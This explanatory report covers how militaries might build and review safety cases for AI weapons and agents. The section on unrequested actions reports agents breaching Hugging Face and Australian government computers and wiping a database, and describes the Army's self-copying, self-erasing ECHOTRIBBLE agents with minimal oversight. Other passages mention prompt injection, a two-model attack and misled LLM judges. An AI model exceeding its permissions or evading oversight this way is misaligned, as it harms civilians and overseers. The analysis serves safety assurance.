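Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with hypothetical command systems. In one, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that screens the main attacking force. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester who samples one case from each class of behaviour might try only the harmless one. The tester would have to define classes by their consequences, such as moves that leave a force unprotected,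 and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all.

Another agent maintains a shared map of ships for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the map, which mixes sightings with the agent's conclusions from earlier sightings. If the agent inferred on Monday that a radar contact was a fishing boat, the officer on Thursday sees the words "fishing boat" and cannot tell that nobody has looked at the vessel. The software version is the same as in the trials, so nothing prompts a new test. Clearing the agent's memory at every watch would restore the tested condition, but it would also erase the map the agent is there to maintain.

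In the third scenario, a lead agent delegates supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the three plans assume different positions and start times, so the error appears only when they are combined. Staff officers might once have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other. The lead agent has replaced those conversations, which removes a check that probably wasn't in any safety document.

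### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent at the invented air base takes 20 steps to turn incoming reports into a draft order for the gun crew, and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, nearly one draft in five will contain a mistake, because the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For 99 per cent of drafts to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

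The errors are not independent, because each output becomes the next input. If the agent misreads a map reference at step 3, it may look up the wrong airspace at step 4 and the wrong units at step 5. With 20 steps per task and a step accuracy of 99 per cent, the share of drafts free of errors can be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. It is 99 per cent if the agent misunderstands 1 task in 100 and gets all 20 steps of it wrong, but makes no other mistakes. It is 80 per cent if no draft contains more than one error.

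Accuracy per step may also fall during the task. Testers often measure a step from a clean start, whereas the fifteenth step of a real task follows fourteen others, which may include an unnoticed mistake. If the first ten steps are each right 99 per cent of the time and the last ten 97 per cent, and errors are otherwise independent, only 67 per cent of drafts will be clean. Checks can raise the share of clean drafts. If a conventional program caught and corrected half of the errors in the original example, that share would rise from 82 to about 90 per cent.

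The team should therefore test whole tasks. Under the zero-failure rule, 59 drafts without an error would support a success rate of 95 per cent. These drafts contain 1,180 steps but count as 59 trials, and only if each draft starts from a different situation. Running one situation 59 times shows how much the agent's answers vary, which the team also needs to know, but not how the agent handles other situations.

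### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims that a safety case might support once the methods mature.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and setting | Scenarios sampled from written operating conditions | An enemy can create conditions that are not on the list |
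| Evaluators can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | People are slow, and AI judges are unreliable |
| A program checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | Attempts to get forbidden actions past it | A commander's intent is hard to turn into exact rules |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting point | Nobody has settled how large a change matters |
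| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays with one item of memory altered | Few systems record where each item came from |
| Corrections reach every copy of wrong information in time | A planted error that testers correct and then trace | Harm may come before the correction does |
| Evidence about single agents also holds for the team | Trials of the team in several arrangements | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
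| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Garbled or contradictory messages | Free text has no specification to test against |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spread | Planted faults | A well-formed message can still be false |
| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the team | Monitoring during trials and in service | The alarm thresholds are unproven |

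The third claim is probably the most useful for a weapon because engineers can support it with conventional code. At the air base, a program could block any draft order that lacks an officer's approval or names a target outside the gun's arc. Like the gun's own monitor, the program could not detect an unwise order that its rules permit.

The second claim matters because an agent can reach the right answer in an unacceptable way, for example by using a database it had no permission to open. Reading the record of every run by hand is slow, so developers use other models as judges. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider such judges better suited to picking out runs for closer examination than to certifying a system.

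Several of the claims need evidence from use in service as well as from trials, and that evidence may never be collected. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

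Richard and colleagues used only public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They ran no experiments and inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in a command system. The ten claims also leave out human supervision, which can only be assessed through experiments with operators. The study is useful for identifying which arguments are missing from the public record, but it gives no failure rate for any system.

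### Teams of agents

Some experimental evidence supports the warning about teams. Richard and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models. Each model gave unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but together they did so 43 per cent of the time. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, not use in a headquarters, but it shows that separate safety cases for two models do not establish that the pair is safe.

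Improvements are also hard to demonstrate. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the base's team adds a checking agent to raise the share of clean drafts from 82 to 85 per cent. The team would need about 2,400 independent runs of each design to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the checking agent uses the same underlying model, it may also misread the same reports, just as one camera picture can mislead both an operator and a classifier.

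### Actions that nobody asked for

Agents have also taken serious actions outside their instructions. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that, within a few months, agents that had not been told to attack anything breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and broke into Australian government computers. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live database.

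These incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. But they show that an agent can act outside its task even when its instructions describe only that task. The hazard list should therefore include unauthorised action, and the safeguard should be a technical limit on access. For example, the agent that drafts orders at the air base should not have the password needed to send them.

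The US Army hopes to use self-copying AI agents against enemy networks, according to contract documents uncovered by The Intercept and described by Help Net Security. Agents in the programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE, would enter a network, copy themselves to nearby devices, disable targets and then erase themselves. The project page says that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists. Experts warned that the agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. An agent that reports as little as possible and then deletes itself would leave few records of any damage there, so the Army could struggle to learn from mistakes.

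The same command is more cautious on its own networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check the agents' work daily, and that the command gradually lets agents do more on their own as they prove capable. The daily checks could produce good evidence if staff record how many errors they find on each type of task, but they would produce much less if automation bias made them a formality.

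### What a closed model withholds

Many military agents depend on commercial models whose inner workings the suppliers keep secret. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A buyer without a model's weights cannot examine its internal activity or keep a working copy for accident investigators. The buyer also lacks a record of the training data, and the supplier may add hidden instructions and filters that change the answers.

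Contracts can fill some of these gaps. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for buying language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask suppliers about training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the use and the risk. But the templates are meant to enforce rules on factual accuracy and political neutrality, and a model could meet both requirements and still confuse two map references. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) adds that the White House rules behind the templates do not apply to national security systems, although agencies may follow them there. A targeting programme should therefore set its own requirements in the contract.

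Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that a supplier may change a model without notice, so the owner of the larger system cannot freeze the version it approved. Suppose the base's agent has produced 300 clean drafts in trials, and the supplier then updates the model. Those drafts are evidence about the old version, and the new one may be better on average but worse at reading map references.

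The team could replay 200 fixed tasks every morning to look for changes. If an update made the agent fail 1 more task in 100, the replay would have about an 87 per cent chance of revealing it. If the update caused 1 more failure in 1,000 tasks, the chance would be only 18 per cent. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change would be better, and a copy that runs on the force's own computers would be better still.

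Pentagon policy instead favours rapid fielding. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the defence secretary makes delivery of the latest models to users within 30 days of public release a main purchasing criterion. Authorising software for a military network routinely takes three to six months. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A 30-day limit leaves little time to repeat the trials for an agent that drafts fire orders, and a newer model is of little use to a commander who does not know where it fails. The memorandum's claim may still hold for a tool that drafts letters.

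### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who controls a supplied model went to court. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked for contract terms that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then said that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a measure that exists to keep foreign enemies from sabotaging American systems. Anthropic responded by suing.

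The courts have disagreed so far. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

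A safety engineer could defend Anthropic's position by arguing that a supplier's limit on use resembles an operating condition. The supplier knows how it trained the model and where its own tests found failures. A use can also be lawful without being well supported by evidence. For example, the law might allow a force to connect a language model to the counter-drone gun even if no one had shown that the model can recognise a helicopter. A buyer who insists on every lawful use has to produce evidence for each one.

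One argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders, unlike companies, answer to an elected government for the use of force. Another is that if a supplier can restrict, alter or withdraw a model, a base could lose its agent during an attack. A contractual ban is also a crude response to unreliability, because it may stay in force after the evidence has improved, and the supplier may be unable to see whether a force complies with it on a classified network.

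A safety case has to address both concerns, whoever wins in court. It should limit each use to what the evidence supports, even where the contract permits more. It should also treat the loss or alteration of the model as a hazard and include a fallback that the crew has practised. This hazard exists with any supplier that runs the model on its own computers, even one that accepts every lawful use.

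### What developers' own safety cases can contribute

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published outlines and templates. These cases focus on catastrophic risks. In a typical case, the developer argues that a model cannot give useful help with a serious cyberattack, or that safeguards would prevent it.

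Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. The developers' cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. In aviation, the argument rests on careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of it. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template in which a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Britain's Military Aviation Authority found the same fault in military safety cases.

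Lee and colleagues explain that engineers discover what a large model can do after training it, so developers have fewer design decisions to cite in a safety case and must rely more on tests. But they still choose the training data, the methods and when to stop training, and a case can include their reasons. Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests are often rigorous and could form an important part of a fuller case.

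A military team can use those results as evidence about one component if they cover the exact version it will field and, ideally, if somebody outside the company has checked them. Suppose a developer reports that hostile instructions hidden in a document take control of its model in 2% of attempts. The team at the air base would then know to keep the agent away from documents an enemy could have written, and to run its own tests of that barrier.

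The developer's safety case cannot show that the agent is safe at the base, because it does not cover the base's databases, the agent's memory, the gun crew or the enemy. Some of its arguments may not apply to military use. For example, if the developer argues that the model is safe because it refuses to help plan attacks, and the force buys a version without those refusals, that argument no longer holds.

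## Assembling the argument and having it challenged

The gun's team now has trial results, data records, a weapon review and experiments with operators. To turn this evidence into a safety case, the team has to write down why it supports the top claim, and people who did not write that argument have to look for flaws in it.

### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its main shapes. A rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a claim is divided into smaller ones. A circle holds evidence. Solid-headed arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a claim that is not yet supported.

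For the gun, a rectangle might contain the limit on mistaking crewed aircraft for drones, with an arrow to a circle labelled "report on the silent trial". A reader can quickly see which claims have nothing beneath them, but a circle looks the same whether the report is excellent or worthless. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the Nimrod Review, describes diagrams yards long and warns against finding comfort in complexity.

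### The gun's argument in full

An indented outline can hold the same content as a diagram. All the results below are invented.

- **Top claim:** Within its written operating conditions, the gun keeps unintended harm within the limits for its five hazards, further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain, and the base can use the gun lawfully.
  - *Context:* the operating conditions, the list of hazards and limits, and version 3.2 of the classifier.
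  - *Strategy:* argue separately for reliability, robustness, data, lawful use and control.
  - *Justification for stopping here:* a cost comparison, on the basis of which the team declined a £50,000 thermal camera.
  - **1. Reliability:** In ordinary conditions, the gun meets all five limits.
    - *Evidence on aircraft:* 7,200 movements in the silent trial without a mistake, and 299 tests of the transponder check without a failure.
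    - *Evidence on drones:* 200 staged attacks, of which the gun engaged 190.
    - *Evidence on fragments and maintenance:* 300 live firings with nothing outside the cleared ground, a ballistic calculation, and a test of the maintenance key.
    - *Assumption:* the classifier and the transponder check fail for unrelated reasons.
    - *Unsupported:* hazard 2, an aircraft crossing behind a drone. No drones appeared in the silent trial.
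  - **2. Robustness:** The gun stays within its limits at the edges of its conditions and under attack, and stops firing autonomously outside them.
    - *Evidence:* 64 live runs covering every three-way combination of conditions, tests with a delayed or broken tower link, and a four-week search by six specialists for a way to cause a wrongful shot.
    - *Assumption:* friendly aircraft keep their transponders on.
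    - *Weak point:* no test range could reproduce the expected jamming.
  - **3. Data:** The training data fit the task, and the data in use are correct and current.
    - *Evidence:* picture counts for each combination of conditions, records of origin, a final test set filmed at another base, and a dated survey of the cleared ground.
    - *Assumption:* aircraft positions arrive no more than two seconds late.
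    - *Weak point:* nobody knows what data the supplier's original image model learned from.
  - **4. Lawful use:** The weapon is lawful, and the commander can judge each period of autonomous fire.
    - *Evidence:* the weapon review and its conditions, separate error rates for protected aircraft, and the commander's written assessments.
    - *Assumption:* civilian drones stay out of closed airspace.
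    - *Weak point:* only 200 of the 7,200 movements were air ambulances, enough to support an error rate of 1 in 67.
  - **5. Control:** The operator understands the gun and can stop it.
    - *Evidence:* tests of the five conditions for control, and of the stop button at every stage of an engagement.
    - *Assumption:* the operator has no other task.
    - *Weak point:* operators stopped only 12 of 40 planted mistakes, so the other sub-claims cannot count on them.

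### Narrowing the top claim

The worst gap is in the protection of aircraft. The silent trial supports an error rate of 1 in 2,400 for the classifier, and the other tests suggest that the transponder check lets through at most 1 in 100 of the classifier's mistakes. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the evidence supports a rate of one wrongful decision to fire in 240,000 encounters. That is about 30 times the limit of one in 7.3 million.

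The missing trials would take 30,000 years, so the team has to claim less. The risk owner allows one wrongful decision in 10,000 years and reserves half of that for hazard 2. At the rate the evidence supports, the gun stays within the other half only if it meets no more than 12 crewed aircraft a year in autonomous mode, compared with 730 now. Holding departures during alerts would cut the number to 73, and using autonomous mode for only a sixth of the alert hours would then cut it to about 12.

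Hazard 2 needs new evidence. The team could add a conventional rule that stops the gun when the radar shows a second object near the line of fire, then test it with staged crossings. The claim about drones must shrink too, since 190 successes in 200 attacks support a true rate of at least 9 in 10, but not 19 in 20. The narrower claim might read:

> In autonomous mode, the gun wrongly decides to fire at a crewed aircraft entering the arc at most once in 240,000 encounters, provided that the tower is holding departures and no more than 12 such aircraft enter the arc each year. It engages at least 9 of every 10 attacking drones in the conditions tested. This claim does not cover jamming. Autonomous fire may not begin until the rule for crossing aircraft has passed its tests.

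This weapon is less useful than the one the base wanted, and the risk owner may decide that one missed drone in ten is too many. But that decision will at least be based on the gun the team tested.

### How confident the team can be

The top claim depends on all five sub-claims being true. Suppose the team thinks each has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77 per cent, the same figure as for the operator's five conditions for control.

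The five sub-claims are probably not independent, because poor training data would undermine both reliability and robustness. If they are either all true or all false, the chance that all five are true is 95 per cent. In the worst case, no two are ever false together, so the 5 per cent chances of error add up to 25 per cent, and the team can be sure only that the chance of all five being true is at least 75 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent however the errors are related, the team would need 99 per cent for each sub-claim.

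The same arithmetic applies to the figure of 1 in 240,000, which combines two results that each have 95 per cent statistical confidence. The guaranteed confidence in the combination is only 90 per cent, even if the failures are unrelated, as assumed.

Researchers have proposed several ways to carry such numbers through a whole argument, but few practitioners trust these methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. One interviewee asked how anybody would defend a figure of 86 per cent to a regulator. Another said that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because people trust numbers.

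The methods also need many inputs. One requires at least three numbers for every element of the argument, so a case with 500 elements would need at least 1,500, most of them guesses. Diemert and colleagues also cite Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the published examples of several such methods and mostly failed or got implausible results.

The gun's team should therefore keep only the numbers that come from counting something, such as aircraft movements or planted mistakes. A figure of "95 per cent lawful" has no such basis. For the other sub-claims, the team can state in words which doubts remain and what would happen if they proved right. The 77 per cent calculation is still a useful warning that five strong sub-claims can combine into a rather weak argument, but no one should approve a weapon because a formula produced 0.87 instead of 0.82.

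### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might fail. GSN's extension for drawing defeaters distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true.

To find them, a reviewer goes through the argument one step at a time and asks how the evidence could be accurate and the claim still false. The reviewer then compares the documents with the equipment, the maintenance logs and what crews say they do. For the gun, this might produce four defeaters:

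1. **Transponders (undercutting).** If crews switch off their transponders on approaches where the classifier also struggles, the team can't multiply the two failure rates. In the worst case, the supported rate falls back to 1 in 2,400, or one wrongful decision in 200 years even with only 12 encounters a year.
2. **Familiar aircraft (undercutting).** The same 25 aircraft made most of the 7,200 movements, and pictures of them were in the training data. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a visiting helicopter.
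3. **The exercise log (rebutting).** In a spring exercise, the gun stayed in autonomous mode for 40 minutes after the tower link failed. This contradicts the claim that the gun stops firing autonomously outside its operating conditions.
4. **The thermal camera (undercutting).** The team declined the camera because it would cost £25 million for each death prevented, but that calculation assumed the gun met its limit. At the rate the evidence supports and 730 encounters a year, the cost is about £820,000, and the base should probably buy the camera. With 12 encounters a year, the cost rises to about £50 million and the base could decline it again.

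The team must answer each defeater with new evidence, a change to the gun or a narrower claim. If it can do none of these, the risk owner has to accept the doubt openly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record of what the problem is, where it applies, why it matters, who raised it and when, and how the team dealt with it. They tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users. Such a record would help when the classifier changes, because the team could see which old answers depended on version 3.2.

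*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, treats this search as an essential part of the case. It also suggests a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial cases that did not mention defeaters, or doubts about the argument.

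Twelve of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used defeaters. One of them worked for an organisation that already wrote a safety case for every product release. When its staff first searched for doubts instead of support, they found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of which they could not easily fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests how much an ordinary safety case can miss.

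Practitioners also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters. Two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many remain. If one finds 12 and the other 10, with six in common, they have found 16 together. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so the second's 10 are perhaps half of all the defeaters. That suggests a total of about 20, with about four still to be found. The estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

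### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve, run back along the fuselage and reached a very hot pipe. According to the Military Aviation Authority, quite possibly nothing had broken, because the valve and the pipe were both working as designed.

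The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that BAE Systems and the ministry's project team had drawn it up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It had become a paper exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

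| What went wrong with the Nimrod case | Sign to look for in another case |
|---|---|
| The authors relied on fire detection and suppression equipment that did not exist in that part of the aircraft | Nobody has checked that each listed safeguard is on the fielded system |
| They wrote that the hot pipe was in use only when the engines started, but crews used it throughout flight | No operator has read the description of normal use |
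| They relied on insulation that had gaps and was partly in poor condition | All the evidence comes from new equipment |
| They put leaks from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, while the fleet was having about one a fortnight by 2006 | Nobody has compared the estimates with maintenance records |
| They left 40 per cent of the hazards open | The team calls the case complete while serious hazards remain open |
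| The full case was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site | The people who use the system cannot open the document |

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave added that officials signed off the "completed" case during a slide presentation, and that very few staff at the Nimrods' home base knew it existed. The review also found wider faults in military safety cases. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure instead of whether the argument was right. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance to inspectors.

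Haddon-Cave recommended short "Risk Cases", written inside the armed forces with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The new name was meant to make authors ask how a system could hurt somebody instead of collecting reasons to call it safe, but the ministry kept the name "safety case".

### Whether safety cases work

The Nimrod case is an extreme example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a leading critic of safety cases, says they encourage this bias because engineers must argue that their own system is safe. If she is right, a safety case can do harm by making people more certain that a system is safe without improving their understanding of it.

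Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop the safety case method, concede in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the evidence for its value is poor. The main study of its effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Few real safety cases are public, and hardly anyone has compared similar projects with and without one. Critics propose spending the same money on detailed standards for each kind of product instead.

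The paper responds that most safety activities lack such evidence, so it is more useful to ask whether, and where, safety cases do better than the alternatives. For a learned classifier, detailed standards are a weak alternative until engineers agree on which tests to prescribe. Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. This defence is hard to test because supporters can blame any failure on improper use.

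Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom said that checking confidence in a case had helped their projects. But the researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, and only six had used the results of such checks to support a decision to deploy a system.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show that requiring a safety case prevents accidents, though it gives somewhat more support to requiring a serious attempt to refute the case. An armed force could learn more by giving half of its projects a funded team to write a counter-case, then comparing how many serious faults each half finds before fielding.

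### What an outside review involves

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a rare public example of external review. It examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its AI models. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with the company.

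Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. Together, they then asked which decision the case was meant to support, what the system included, and how it could cause harm. They checked each step of the argument for defeaters and searched for counter-examples to its main premises. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases.

The reviewers found substantial gaps, and several of their lessons would apply to the gun. A developer should supply a description of the whole system and its surroundings, because these reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing one. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, and should be able to send a case back early if the first checks show that essential documents are missing. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally, and found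 the discipline useful but could not directly use the results.

The favourable verdict on the method is weak evidence, because it comes from a single review and Bloomfield helped to design the method. A military system would need at least that much effort. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer could not check the argument in a case of that size in two weeks.

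### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read 500 pages in minutes, so using them to review assurance cases could save effort. Yu and colleagues collected 960 reviews of four published cases from four models. With detailed instructions, the models often gave useful comments. One flagged a claim in a drug pump's case that overdoses had been dealt with, for which the case gave no evidence. But all four models sometimes invented parts of the argument or missed plain errors, and their ratings agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance.

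Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. There is still no public set of correct reviews to compare the models' reviews with. One of the researchers judged all 960 by hand.

Human experts may also disagree about how good a defeater is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of defeaters that a language model had written. For a car's cruise control, the experts gave the same rating to the reasoning behind 42 of 75 defeaters, no more than chance would predict. The researchers then trained software to rate defeaters. It scored well, but it was trained on defeaters the experts agreed on, and reviewers need the most help with those on which experts disagree.

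Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), surveyed 14 earlier works in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and found none that had shown LLMs to be effective at either task. They also point out that supervising a model's review is a different job from reviewing, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A checklist of common defeaters might help as much as an LLM. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

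For the gun, people could reasonably use a model to generate possible defeaters and then check them. Checking a false one takes a few minutes, while a good one may expose a fault. But the case may still be unsound if the model finds nothing wrong, and the model's output should not replace a human reviewer's approval.

### Secrecy and independence inside a ministry

An enemy who read the safety case would learn that the gun is untested against jamming, so the ministry has good reason to keep parts of it secret. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer state that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. The ministry could publish an outline of the argument without the numbers or weak points, and outsiders could still notice if a hazard was missing.

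Some reviewers will not have clearance for everything. They should list what they could not see, and the team should mark those parts of the argument as unreviewed. Otherwise a risk owner may read "independently reviewed" on the cover and assume that somebody checked the secret trial results.

Independence is harder to arrange. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod but did not prevent the failure. The American proposal by Kapusta and colleagues requires a review before fielding but does not specify who should carry it out, so a programme could choose reviewers who depend on its success. Reviewers do not always have to be outsiders. According to the London Review of Books, some of the Nimrod Review's staff came from the ministry, but its readiness to name the people at fault left no doubt about its independence.

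What happens to reviewers if they find a serious fault matters more than who employs them. An officer whose next promotion depends on the gun's programme manager is a poor choice, and so is a company that hopes to win the maintenance contract. The defence laboratory, another armed service or an ally's safety staff might have the right clearances and less to lose. The reviewers should have a budget that the programme cannot cut and should send their findings directly to the risk owner, unedited by the gun's team.

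## Deciding to field the system and keeping that decision valid

The reviewers' findings go to the risk owner, who decides whether the gun may enter service, for which uses and until when. Other officials may have to agree, and their rank depends on the kind of weapon and the risk. After the decision, someone has to notice when the reasons for it no longer hold.

### Who decides in Britain

JSP 936 requires an approval for ethical risk in addition to the usual acceptance of safety risk. The project team rates each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of what could go wrong, and the Ministry of Defence uses the rating to set the level of approval required.

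| Ethical risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

Even a cheap project can therefore reach ministers. AI that helps to apply physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

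The rating covers only the risk that remains if every safeguard works, so a doubtful safeguard can send the decision to an official who is too junior. Suppose the gun's team rates the danger to aircraft as severe without the transponder check and moderate with it. If aircrews switch off their transponders, the gun is more dangerous than its rating suggests, and the decision should have gone to a more senior official. A cautious team would rate the gun with and without its most doubtful safeguard and seek approval at the higher level if the ratings differ.

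Each of the ministry's main organisations also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When the gun passes from its developers to the base, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

### Who decides in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. Early review can prevent years of work on a weapon that officials would not allow to be fielded, and at the later review they can consider test results.

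A weapon with an autonomous mode counts as autonomous even if its crew normally uses another mode. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people;
- supervised weapons that engage objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
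- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so the self-copying agents that the US Army wants for attacking networks would not need this review.

The counter-drone gun probably belongs to the second group, so the four officials might never review it, even though it stands five kilometres from a civil airfield. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, targets and supervision, not on who else it could hurt. The programme must still record why the gun is exempt, before development and again before fielding. If the base later wanted to run the gun without a supervisor or use it against people, it would need senior approval first.

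Exempt weapons must also be tested. The armed services must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are as rare and harmless as possible. These duties apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive does not set specific test protocols for AI, so two programmes could meet it with very different amounts of evidence.

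Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new text had appeared in public by early December, so the January 2023 edition is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it.

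The memorandum requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed review cycle. A programme that takes three years could therefore start under one edition and finish under another, so each approval should record which edition applied. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which other officials review before any publication.

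Another provision requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can switch off an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep approvals valid. The air base team's trials of an agent, for example, lose much of their value if the supplier changes the model without notice.

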